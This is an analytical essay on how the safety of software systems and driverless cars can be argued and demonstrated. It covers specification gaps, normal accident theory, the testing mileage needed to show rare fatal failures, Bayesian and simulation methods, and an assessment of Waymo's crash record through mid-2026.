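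The same gap separates the two steps of the National Research Council's argument for a system's safety. Write S for the specification of the software's behaviour at its interface, R for the *requirement*, meaning what should happen in the world, and E for the assumptions about the environment. The second step then has the form

S and E together imply R.

For traffic lights, R is that cars do not collide at the junction, and S specifies which signals the software sends to the lamps. E includes the assumptions that the lamps respond correctly to these signals and that drivers stop at red. A programmer can prove that the code satisfies S. If all three are written in a formal language, a mathematician might also prove that S and E together imply R. Neither proof shows that E is true, and both remain valid even when a driver goes through a red light.

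At Warsaw, the assumption E was false. In Jackson's account, the software was waiting for pulses from the turning wheels rather than for the landing gear to compress. Jackson argues that if the designers had written the requirement in terms of being on the ground, someone might have examined the assumption more carefully. This is sensible advice, but someone would still have to notice that the assumption could fail on a wet runway.

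Researchers can prove some narrow properties of neural networks, but a pedestrian detector poses a more basic problem because nobody has formally defined what a pedestrian looks like.

### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of his study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that in systems that are both *interactively complex* and *tightly coupled*, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. A tightly coupled system has so little slack between steps that a failure spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, not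 because they are frequent. He wrote of Three Mile Island, "The system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

Perrow did not think backups solve the problem, because they add parts and can encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle Challenger had two rubber seals in each joint of its booster rockets. Managers launched the shuttle in cold weather in 1986 partly because they believed the second seal would hold if the first failed. The cold affected both seals, and the crew died.

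Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers replied by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, such as US air traffic control and aircraft carrier crews. They called these *high-reliability organisations*. On a carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing, and at least three people control the setting of the gear that stops the aircraft. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two schools point by point. The table paraphrases part of his comparison.

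| Issue | High-reliability school | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Good design and management can prevent accidents | Accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems |
| Priority of safety | Leaders can put safety first | Safety competes with other goals |
| Backups | They make the system safer | They add complexity and encourage risk-taking |
| Decisions in a crisis | People closest to the danger should decide | Complexity calls for local decisions, but tight coupling calls for central control |
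| Learning | Organisations learn from accidents and near misses | Blame and poor reporting get in the way |

Sagan examined near misses with US nuclear weapons and largely sided with Perrow. But *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) points out that the same record can support either school, because a near miss may be evidence of luck or of effective defences.

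Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, and her co-authors criticised both sides. Perrow had classified industries by their complexity and coupling, but his classification predicted their accident records badly. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous category, yet airliners rarely crash and no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Mines and oil refineries have had many accidents, although he put mining and manufacturing in safer categories. Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they failed, which would make the theory partly circular.

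Engineers also choose how tightly to couple a system's parts. The authors argue that air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Designers can also remove a hazard, for instance by replacing a toxic material with a harmless one, which may also simplify the system.

The high-reliability researchers selected organisations with good records and credited those records to the practices they found there, without showing that the same practices would work elsewhere. These organisations also had unusual advantages. Their technology changed slowly, and their staff understood nearly all of it. A sailor who aborts a landing in peacetime almost always makes things safer, whereas a pilot who does so at a busy airport may fly into the path of another aircraft. A car company that keeps updating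 its software for use on public roads has few of these advantages. Even the researchers' own claims were modest. In *Organizing for Reliability*, one researcher recalls that the best of these organisations were "nearly error free".

The Tempe crash only partly fits Perrow's theory. Several features of Uber's system combined to make the crash possible and left almost no time to prevent it. But Uber chose many of these features, and better management could have interrupted the sequence of events at several points, so calling the crash inevitable would understate the company's responsibility.

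Leveson and her colleagues accept Perrow's core argument that a system is more likely to contain undetected design errors when it has too many interactions for engineers to analyse or test thoroughly. They disagree with him about whether this makes accidents inevitable in whole industries. They also think both schools wrongly assumed that accidents start with a failed component.

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999 even though its legs, engines and software all worked as specified. When the legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals. The software interpreted these as a sign of landing and shut down the engines too early. Proving that each component met its own specification would not have saved the spacecraft, because the error lay in how the specifications fitted together.

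A wider proof, covering the legs and the software together, could have exposed the error. Engineers knew about the false signals and considered them normal, but somebody would have had to include them in the model. With enough time, people can prove that one component, or several together, meets a specification, but no proof can show that the specification describes the real world correctly.

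## How much testing would show that fatal failures are rare enough?

Engineers test what they cannot prove about a system's safety by running it in the real world or in simulation and counting the failures. If it runs for long enough without killing anyone, they can claim with some confidence that fatal failures are rare. Showing that failures are as rare as people expect for aircraft and cars can take from several years to hundreds of thousands of years.

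### A test with no failures

Suppose a system fails fatally at a constant average rate of λ times an hour, and what happens in one hour does not affect the next. The chance that it runs for t hours without such a failure is

P(no failure in t hours) = e^(−λt).

An engineer wants to claim that λ is below some limit p. The danger is that a system with a rate of p or more passes the test by luck. The chance of that is at most e^(−pt), and the engineer picks a small number α, often 5 per cent, which this chance must not exceed. Solving e^(−pt) ≤ α for t gives

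t ≥ ln(1/α) / p.

With α at 5 per cent, ln(1/α) is about 3, so the test must last about three times the average interval between failures at the limit. Engineers call the result 95 per cent confidence, meaning that a system with a failure rate at or above the limit would fail the test at least 95 times in 100. It does not mean that this particular system has a 95 per cent probability of being safe.

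Aviation commonly allows a critical system to fail catastrophically no more than about once in a billion flight hours. At that limit, the rule requires

t ≈ 3 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours ≈ 342,000 years.

Testing many copies at once shortens the calendar time, but a thousand copies would still need 342 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) analyzes a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. With 10,000 copies on test, the first failure would take 114 years on average. The two NASA researchers saw only two options, relaxing the requirement or giving up trying to confirm it by experiment, and they found neither appealing.

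The target is reasonable. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just meets the target would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. That figure implies about 100 million flying hours for the fleet. Even if the fleet flew them all without a failure, that would provide only about a thirtieth of the evidence the rule requires.

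The rule is much easier to satisfy when the limit is modest. For a system that acts only in an emergency, engineers count demands instead of hours. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, put the requirement at about 4,600 failure-free demands for 99 per cent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The software meant to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England originally had to meet a limit of one failure in 10,000. According to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011), experts could not agree that the evidence supported that figure. The regulators reviewed the rest of the plant's protection, which includes a simpler second shutdown system, and accepted one in 1,000. Extensive testing after the reactor received its licence supported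 the accepted figure with high confidence.

### Road deaths

Cars fall between the reactor and the aircraft. In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a study for the RAND Corporation, applied the rule to fully autonomous cars. Crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people for every 100 million miles of driving in 2013. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its maker would need

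3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance.

A single death makes the test longer. The maker then needs the chance of seeing no deaths or one death, at the human rate, to be at most 5 per cent. If m is the number of deaths that human drivers would cause on average over the same distance, the condition is

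e^(−m) · (1 + m) ≤ 0.05.

This gives m ≈ 4.74, or about 435 million miles. Two deaths raise the figure to about 578 million. The maker also has to choose the plan in advance. If it intends to stop at 275 million miles but, after one death, continues to 435 million, a car exactly as dangerous as a human driver has two chances to pass. This raises its overall probability of passing from 5 per cent to about 7.6 per cent.

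The test would also fail many cars that are safer than human drivers. A car that kills half as often as human drivers has about a 22 per cent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. To avoid rejecting most such cars, a regulator needs a longer test that allows for some deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated the distances needed to support several safety claims, all at 95 per cent confidence.

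| Claim | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20 per cent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20 per cent better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row assumes that the maker wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If the improvement is only a 5 per cent reduction in deaths, the distance rises to 215 billion miles. These figures also assume that the human death rate is fixed and exactly known, but it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. It would probably change again before a small fleet finished its test.

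The right-hand column suggests a shortcut. In a message to a safety engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, proposed counting crashes instead of deaths, since driverless cars will keep the seat belts and airbags that prevent most crashes from being fatal. He read the required distance off the RAND chart as about a million miles. This is a sensible place to start, because it would quickly reveal a car that crashes more often than human drivers do. But it assumes that driverless cars have the same mixture of minor and deadly crashes as human drivers. A car might have almost no minor crashes yet fail to brake for a truck across the road, as the Teslas at Williston and Delray Beach did. Such a car could have a higher death rate than human drivers despite crashing much less often.

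A larger fleet also shortens the wait. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, pointed out that 10,000 cars could cover the distance in six weeks, and concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test. Such deployment makes the public part of the test. If the cars are exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they will kill about three people on average over that distance.

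### What the miles have to be like

The rule assumes that each hour or mile is independent of the others. Uber's test cars had driven the loop in Tempe about 50,000 times before one of them killed a woman there. Each lap repeated most of the situations from the lap before, so those miles provided much less information than the same number of miles on different roads. Miles driven by a hundred identical cars in one snowstorm aren't independent either, because a fault triggered by snow may affect all the cars at once.

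The test conditions must also match those of later use, because a failure rate depends on the environment as well as the software. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 1993 that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

Testers also have to recognise every failure. A death is hard to overlook, but test cars usually carry an operator who takes over before a crash, so engineers must work out what the car would have done on its own. If they judge too generously, the car will look safer than it is.

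Finally, the rule assumes that the system doesn't change during the test. Developers of driverless cars routinely break this assumption by using test drives to find and correct faults.

### What a clean record predicts

Littlewood and Strigini also looked at the problem from the point of view of someone who already has a clean record and wants to know how long it will last. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with probabilities that express a belief about the failure rate (the *prior*) and updates them as evidence comes in. Suppose the observer has no useful prior knowledge and treats every possible rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure,

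P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. Its chance of survival is 95 per cent over about the next 53 hours, which is one nineteenth of the time it has already run. To have an even chance of running for a billion hours without failure, a system must already have run for a billion hours without failure.

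Observers of a carefully built machine may know more about it than this calculation assumes, but a somewhat better-informed prior does not help much. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of an observer who wants even odds of a million hours without failure but will test for only a thousand. This observer essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. They accepted that people could disagree about how to represent ignorance, but such disagreements cannot close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

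Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and stood by their basic message. They pointed out that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what anyone could demonstrate, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, although other writers often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Some engineers they respected wanted to stop attaching probabilities to design faults, while others cited the 1993 argument to defend the existing practice of certifying aircraft software without a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini replied that the two groups disagree about which practices make dangerous failures rarer, and that this is a question about probabilities. They were most disappointed by the lack of records. After two decades, for instance, nobody was collecting data on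 how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false.

### Extrapolating from repairs

As developers test, fix the faults they find and test again, the intervals between failures usually grow. A *reliability-growth model* fits a curve to these intervals and extends it to predict the failure rate of the latest version. This lets developers use evidence from all earlier versions, but it assumes that the trend will continue and that the latest repair did no harm.

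Reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 seconds after 6,380 seconds of testing. After 74,364 seconds, nearly twelve times as much testing, the estimate had risen to only 1,054 seconds, less than four times as long. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones are harder to find, and removing them helps less. In a study of large IBM systems, about a third of the faults would each appear only about once in 5,000 years of running.

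Butler and Finelli tried the method on experimental data from six small programs. In one of them, repairing six faults cut the chance of failure on each input from 98 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent. They fitted a curve and extended it to the level that their ten-hour flight required. The programmers would have to remove 23 faults, and finding the last of them alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs, the equivalent figures ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Butler and Finelli generously assumed that the curve would hold far beyond the range of the data.

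Growth models are more useful where failures are common. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applied them to 51 months of data from Waymo's self-driving test cars on *disengagements*, occasions when a human took over from the software. Disengagements happen often enough to show a trend. However, a fall in disengagements does not show how fast the risk of death is falling, because disengagements and deaths may have different causes.

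### Starting with a belief

Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, such as how its builders worked and what other analysis has found. But few experts can state a probability for every possible failure rate. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only one or two statements from them and uses the worst case consistent with those statements.

Bishop and colleagues start from a single statement. Suppose an expert is 99 per cent confident that a system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands. In the worst case, the system fails at exactly that rate if the expert is right, and on every demand if the expert is wrong. With y for the claimed limit and x for the doubt, the chance of failure on the next demand is at most

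x + y − xy,

which here is about 0.01. A statement about one failure in 100,000 therefore justifies a claim of only about one in 100, because the 1 per cent of doubt dominates the result. To claim one in 1,000 by this method, the expert's doubt has to be below one in 1,000 as well.

Testing then helps a great deal, because a single success rules out a system that fails on every demand. After 1,000 demands without a failure, the worst remaining possibility is a system that fails about once in 1,000 demands, which is often enough to matter but rare enough to have produced no failures in the test. Repeating the worst-case calculation with this evidence lowers the chance of failure on the next demand to about 1.4 in 100,000. An observer with no prior knowledge would put it at about one in 1,000 after the same test, roughly 70 times higher.

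Most of that improvement comes from the expert. The test has removed much of the doubt, but the figure of one in 100,000 was in the opinion from the start, and somebody has to justify it. A good track record provides less support than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini showed that if a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer without other knowledge should give it a probability of

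(n + 1) / (n + 2)

of succeeding again. Ten successes give about 92 per cent. Reaching 99 per cent takes 98 successful projects, all similar enough to the new one to count.

Zhao and colleagues developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference for driverless cars and concluded that prior knowledge could bring substantial advantages if the car's design justifies high confidence in its safety before road testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), which extends this work, points out that machine learning rules out most of the established methods by which engineers gain such confidence, so developers have to rely more on testing. The method is therefore least helpful for machine-learning components, where it is most needed, unless designers can base the prior on another part of the car, such as a simple braking system that they can analyse thoroughly.

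### Simulating the dangerous moments

Most miles are uneventful. A simulator can skip them and present the software with thousands of emergencies, a technique known as accelerated testing. The total risk is a weighted sum,

P(fatal failure per mile) = Σ w_i · P(failure | situation i),

where w_i is the number of times per mile that situation i comes up in real driving. The simulator oversamples the dangerous situations in order to estimate the probabilities of failure, and the weights then restore the true proportions.

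Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars at night once in every 100,000 miles. The car's maker wants to show that this situation causes fewer than one death per 100 million miles, so the car may fail fatally in at most one such encounter in 1,000. By the usual rule, 3,000 simulated encounters without a failure are enough for 95 per cent confidence. On the road, the car would have to drive about 300 million miles to have 3,000 such encounters.

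This reduces the testing needed more than any of the other methods, but the result depends on the weights. If pedestrians actually step out three times as often as the maker believes, the risk is three times as high as calculated, and running more simulated encounters will not reveal the error. The simulated pedestrians also have to affect the network as real ones would, including in the dark. The calculated risk leaves out any situation that nobody thought to simulate, however much that situation adds to the real risk. Uber's designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and they might well have left such crossings out of a simulator too.

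In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini welcomed the very long simulated tests that cheap computers had made feasible. They added that the doubt then shifts to the test harness, which feeds situations to the software, and the *oracle*, which judges whether each response was correct. A million simulated passes prove little if the oracle counts some collisions as passes. Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulation, among other methods, but warned that even with all of them it may be impossible to establish that driverless cars are safe before the public uses the cars.

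### A statistical certificate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose turning tests of this kind into a formal certificate for AI systems. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of disturbances that the system must withstand, ε. The developer would then take pictures that the network classifies correctly, add random disturbances such as glare or sensor noise, and measure how close the network comes to a wrong answer. A statistical tool called RoMA fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to these measurements and uses it to estimate the probability of an error. A second tool, gRoMA, averages the results over many pictures and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the average plus this margin is no higher than δ.

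The proposal usefully requires somebody to state the acceptable risk in public before the test. Its method is much less convincing at the failure rate in Levy and Perl's example, which limits an automatic braking system to one failure in a billion hours. They present the example as a proof of concept and have not certified a real system.

They calculate the margin with a general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, and note that a developer can use it to work out the sample size in advance. To bring the margin down to one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, the developer needs at least

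n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ pictures.

At a billion pictures a second, this would take more than 70 years, even if the network never came close to an error. The rule for failure-free testing would require only about 4.6 billion independent trials for the same level. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many more because it doesn't take into account that failures are rare.

The normal curve allows RoMA to estimate rare errors from a limited number of disturbed pictures. In tests on networks of about 300 neurons, small enough for an exact count, its estimates came within 1 per cent of the true probabilities. This is useful evidence about common errors, but a probability of one in a billion lies far out in the tail of the curve, where a departure too small to notice in the middle can change the estimate by a large factor. Levy and Perl acknowledge that some data do not fit the curve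 and that the formal guarantee then fails.

A more basic problem is that the developer starts from pictures that the network already gets right, so the score measures how stable those correct answers are. If the network misses the man in the dark coat outright, his picture never enters the sample. The test also yields a probability per picture, and converting that into the hourly rate used in the limit requires an assumption about how often a miss in one picture persists through the next.

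### After an update

All of these methods assume that the system stays the same. A repaired version is probably better, but the repair can introduce a new fault, and the old version's record doesn't limit how bad that fault might be. For safety-critical software, Littlewood conservatively advises treating the repaired program as a new one and counting only the failure-free operation since the last repair.

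This advice is hard to follow for cars. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night covers about 1.8 million miles a month. If its maker updates the software every month, that driving can show with 95 per cent confidence only that each version kills fewer than about 164 people per 100 million miles, which is 150 times the human rate. Even with 10,000 cars, this upper limit would be about one and a half times the human rate.

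Discarding all the old evidence after a small change to conventional software seems excessive, because a programmer who alters one isolated function can argue, and sometimes prove, that the rest of the program behaves as before. Retraining a neural network, however, typically shifts weights throughout the network, so its makers can't point to a part they left unchanged. For example, the new version may be better at recognising people in dark coats but worse at recognising cyclists.

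*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) considers a driverless car that stays in one city while the seasons change. Reusing the summer's evidence blindly in winter could lead to overconfidence, while discarding it would waste information and require more testing. The paper proposes using conservative Bayesian inference to combine the old evidence with new evidence from after the change, which reduces the amount of new testing. The method deals with changes in the surroundings but not in the software, and somebody still has to justify how far the old evidence applies.

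Developers can also replay earlier situations to the new version and check that it still handles them. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a paper on repeatedly updated robots, recommends such checks but says that safety evidence can be reused only while its assumptions and statistical limits still apply. Repeated testing can break those limits. If a company puts 20 unacceptable updates through a test that each has a 5 per cent chance of passing, one will pass on average. If engineers use test results to improve the next version, that version may do well on the same test because they tuned it to those situations, so they need new ones to judge it fairly.

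## What does the record of driverless cars show so far?

In 2016 Kalra concluded that widespread deployment would be the true test of driverless cars. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, has come closest to carrying out that test. According to Waymo, by the end of June 2026 its taxis had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat: 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67 million in Los Angeles and the rest in Austin and Atlanta.

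That is almost exactly the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated a fleet would need to drive without a death to pass their test. But the total combines miles driven by many versions of the software and hardware, so it is not a strict application of that test. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) quotes a total of 170.7 million miles at the end of 2025, which suggests that more than a third of the miles were driven in 2026.

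### Waymo's own comparison

Waymo takes its crash data from the reports it has to file with NHTSA, and compares them with police records of crashes involving human drivers in the same counties. It counts every crash in which something touched one of its moving or waiting cars, whoever was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
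| Airbag fired in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Airbag fired in the car itself | 0.05 | 1.06 | −95% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes. Waymo puts the difference at 55, which implies that its cars had about three crashes and human drivers would have had about 58. If crashes happen independently, a count of three is compatible with a true reduction of 85 to 99 per cent. For injuries of any severity, the counts are about 183 and 1,024, and the same calculation gives a range of 79 to 85 per cent. These ranges allow for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the human benchmark.

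Waymo adjusts that benchmark in several ways. It leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven little. It gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, because crash rates are higher in dense parts of a city. For injuries, it also corrects for crashes not reported to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32 per cent of the total. Without this correction, the 82 per cent reduction would shrink to about 74 per cent. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. It also cannot adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

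Comparisons with human drivers can also mislead if they count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A company can count only its own cars, so the fair comparison is with crashed vehicles per mile. In the United States in 2022, human drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Using the first figure would make a driverless fleet look nearly twice as bad as it is relative to human drivers.

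Waymo's researchers developed these methods in peer-reviewed papers. The most recent, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The figures to June 2026 show the same pattern, with 15 such crashes with injuries against an expected 404. The reduction in rear-end crashes was much smaller, with 88 against an expected 169.

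### Checks by insurers

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, took a different approach to the reporting problem. In the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash narratives that operators sent to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or well-known branding. Only 159 of the 736 crashes met that test, even with doubtful cases included. Of those 159, 64 involved a driverless Waymo, over about 50 million miles of driving.

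| Crash | Waymo crashes | Rate relative to human drivers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Waymo hit the car ahead | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Another car hit the Waymo from behind | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
| With a pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| With a cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

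The first two results are solid. The pedestrian and cyclist results could reflect either an improvement or a deterioration. The researchers say their coding is subjective, but they found some support for their judgments. The NHTSA reports mentioned police involvement in 68 per cent of the crashes they judged reportable and only 16 per cent of those they rejected. Still, the mileage in this study comes from Waymo, whose website quotes an IIHS officer under the heading of safety research partners.

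Empty cars explain part of the drop in Waymo's injury crashes, since nobody was inside the Waymo in 31 of the 64 crashes. They cannot explain all of it, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's airbag crashes fell by about as much as its injury crashes.

The two studies' results differ most for San Francisco. Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there, while the rates that Teoh and colleagues calculated imply 76 per cent fewer. In Phoenix the two human benchmarks are almost identical, at about 1.33 injury crashes per million miles, once Waymo's correction for unreported crashes is removed. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still about 3.6 times as high as the other, probably because the IIHS researchers averaged over the whole urbanised area, while Waymo weighted its figure towards the dense districts where its taxis work. Waymo's choice seems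 better in principle, but it makes the result depend heavily on how well the weighting captures the extra danger of those streets.

Insurance claims provide evidence that doesn't depend on police reports. A 2024 study led by the reinsurance company Swiss Re covered 3.8 million Waymo miles and found 76 per cent fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. Three of its six authors also co-wrote Waymo's crash papers. A follow-up covered 25.3 million miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims. Compared with cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which have better safety equipment than the average car on the road, the reductions were still 86 and 90 per cent. These are liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the car's side, so they partly measure who was to blame, and a taxi that is often hit by other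 drivers will have a better record on claims than on crashes.

### Other fleets

Nobody can repeat these calculations for Waymo's competitors, because operators must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Tesla poses a further problem because it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in 2025 with employees on board to supervise, and crashes on such trips reflect the performance of the car and the human monitor together.

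California collected mileage from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) used this data to compare fleets within San Francisco and found that Cruise's driverless cars crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. The sample was small, with about a million driverless miles for Waymo and three quarters of a million for Cruise, but the difference is still a reason not to generalize from Waymo's results to all driverless cars. Cruise stopped running its driverless taxis in October 2023, after one of them dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path.

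Researchers can also compare the kinds of crashes each fleet has. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports to NHTSA, without needing mileage data. If a fleet has cut its intersection crashes by a larger percentage than its other crashes, intersection crashes will make up a smaller share of its total. But a fleet that crashed twice as often in every situation would have the same shares, so this method cannot show which fleet is safer.

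### Deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the reports from any operator between July 2021 and December 2024, but this is only weak evidence that driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Human drivers in the areas they studied were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. (This rate counts each vehicle in a fatal crash, so it is not comparable with the national rate of deaths per mile.) At that rate, human drivers would have been in 1.1 fatal crashes on average over Waymo's 50 million miles, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

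At the human rate, there would be about six fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, it has too few miles for a meaningful test. However, its "serious injury or worse" category includes fatal crashes and contains about three crashes in total, so at most three should be fatal. This limit is slightly uncertain, because Waymo lists a crash as "unknown" until it has obtained the police report. The conclusion depends on how far below the limit the true number is.

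| Fatal crashes to June 2026 | 95% interval per 100 million miles | Human rate of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.4 | above the interval |
| 1 | 0.01 to 2.1 | just above the interval |
| 2 | 0.1 to 2.7 | inside the interval |
| 3 | 0.2 to 3.2 | inside the interval |

Waymo's fatal crash rate would be clearly lower than that of human drivers only if its cars had been in no fatal crashes. With one, the difference is smaller than the uncertainty in the human rate, which is drawn from a different mix of cities and years. The data show fewer injuries, including serious ones, but do not yet establish that Waymo's cars reduce deaths. They probably do, given how far serious injuries have fallen. But that is an inference from less severe crashes, and a rare fatal fault could keep deaths from falling in the same way.

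Waymo's researchers have also used simulation to reconstruct fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with the company's software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging for the kinds of fatal crash that human drivers have, but the sample contains only those crashes, so it cannot reveal new kinds that only software would cause.

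None of these counts distinguishes being involved in a fatal crash from causing it. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Two weeks earlier, a crash in Los Angeles left a woman critically injured. Another car had struck a pedestrian pushing a cart, swerved across the road and hit a Waymo, according to the company's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026). Neither account suggests that the Waymo started the sequence. Waymo records the worst injury to anyone in a crash, so the Los Angeles crash should enter its statistics as a serious one. This is fair because the figures for human drivers also include those who did not cause their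 crashes.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child's injuries were minor. The car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact, according to the company statement in AutoSpies' *Waymo Reveals One Of Its Self Driving Vehicles Has Struck A Child*.

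A crash rate cannot show whether the car did well in this one case. Waymo instead compared it with a hypothetical human driver, who the company said would probably have reacted later and hit the child at about 14 mph, as bzh.life's *Роботаксі Waymo збило дитину в США* ("Waymo robotaxi hits child in the US") reported. Waymo's research uses a modelled driver of this kind, who is sober and already looking at the danger. This is a stricter standard than crash statistics, which include drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating the average human does not make a car "safe".

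Some arithmetic shows what such a comparison depends on. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v₀ to speed v₁ travels

d = (v₀² − v₁²) / 2a.

With hard braking of 7 m/s², a car takes about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph and about 1.3 metres to slow from 17 to 14 mph. If the imaginary driver also approached at 17 mph, that driver travelled an extra 2.3 metres before braking, which takes 0.3 seconds. That delay in the assumed reaction time accounts for the whole difference between the two impacts, and people's reaction times vary by more than that.

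The more serious objection concerns how the car was driving before the child appeared. NHTSA is examining whether it showed enough caution for a place with a school, a crossing guard, other children and double-parked cars, and the NTSB has opened its own investigation. BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child* points out that human drivers know that children behave unpredictably and that an SUV can hide one. On the assumptions above, if the slower-reacting driver had come down the street at 12 mph for this reason and the child had run out at the same moment, the car would have stopped just short of the child. A model that starts both drivers at the same speed when the child appears leaves out the possibility that the human had already slowed down.

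### A low average with a repeated mistake in it

The Santa Monica crash is presumably one of the seven in which a Waymo injured a pedestrian, compared with the 93 that human drivers would have had. Waymo can have a very good record with pedestrians even though one of its cars drove too fast past a school, because an average is a poor guide to any single situation.

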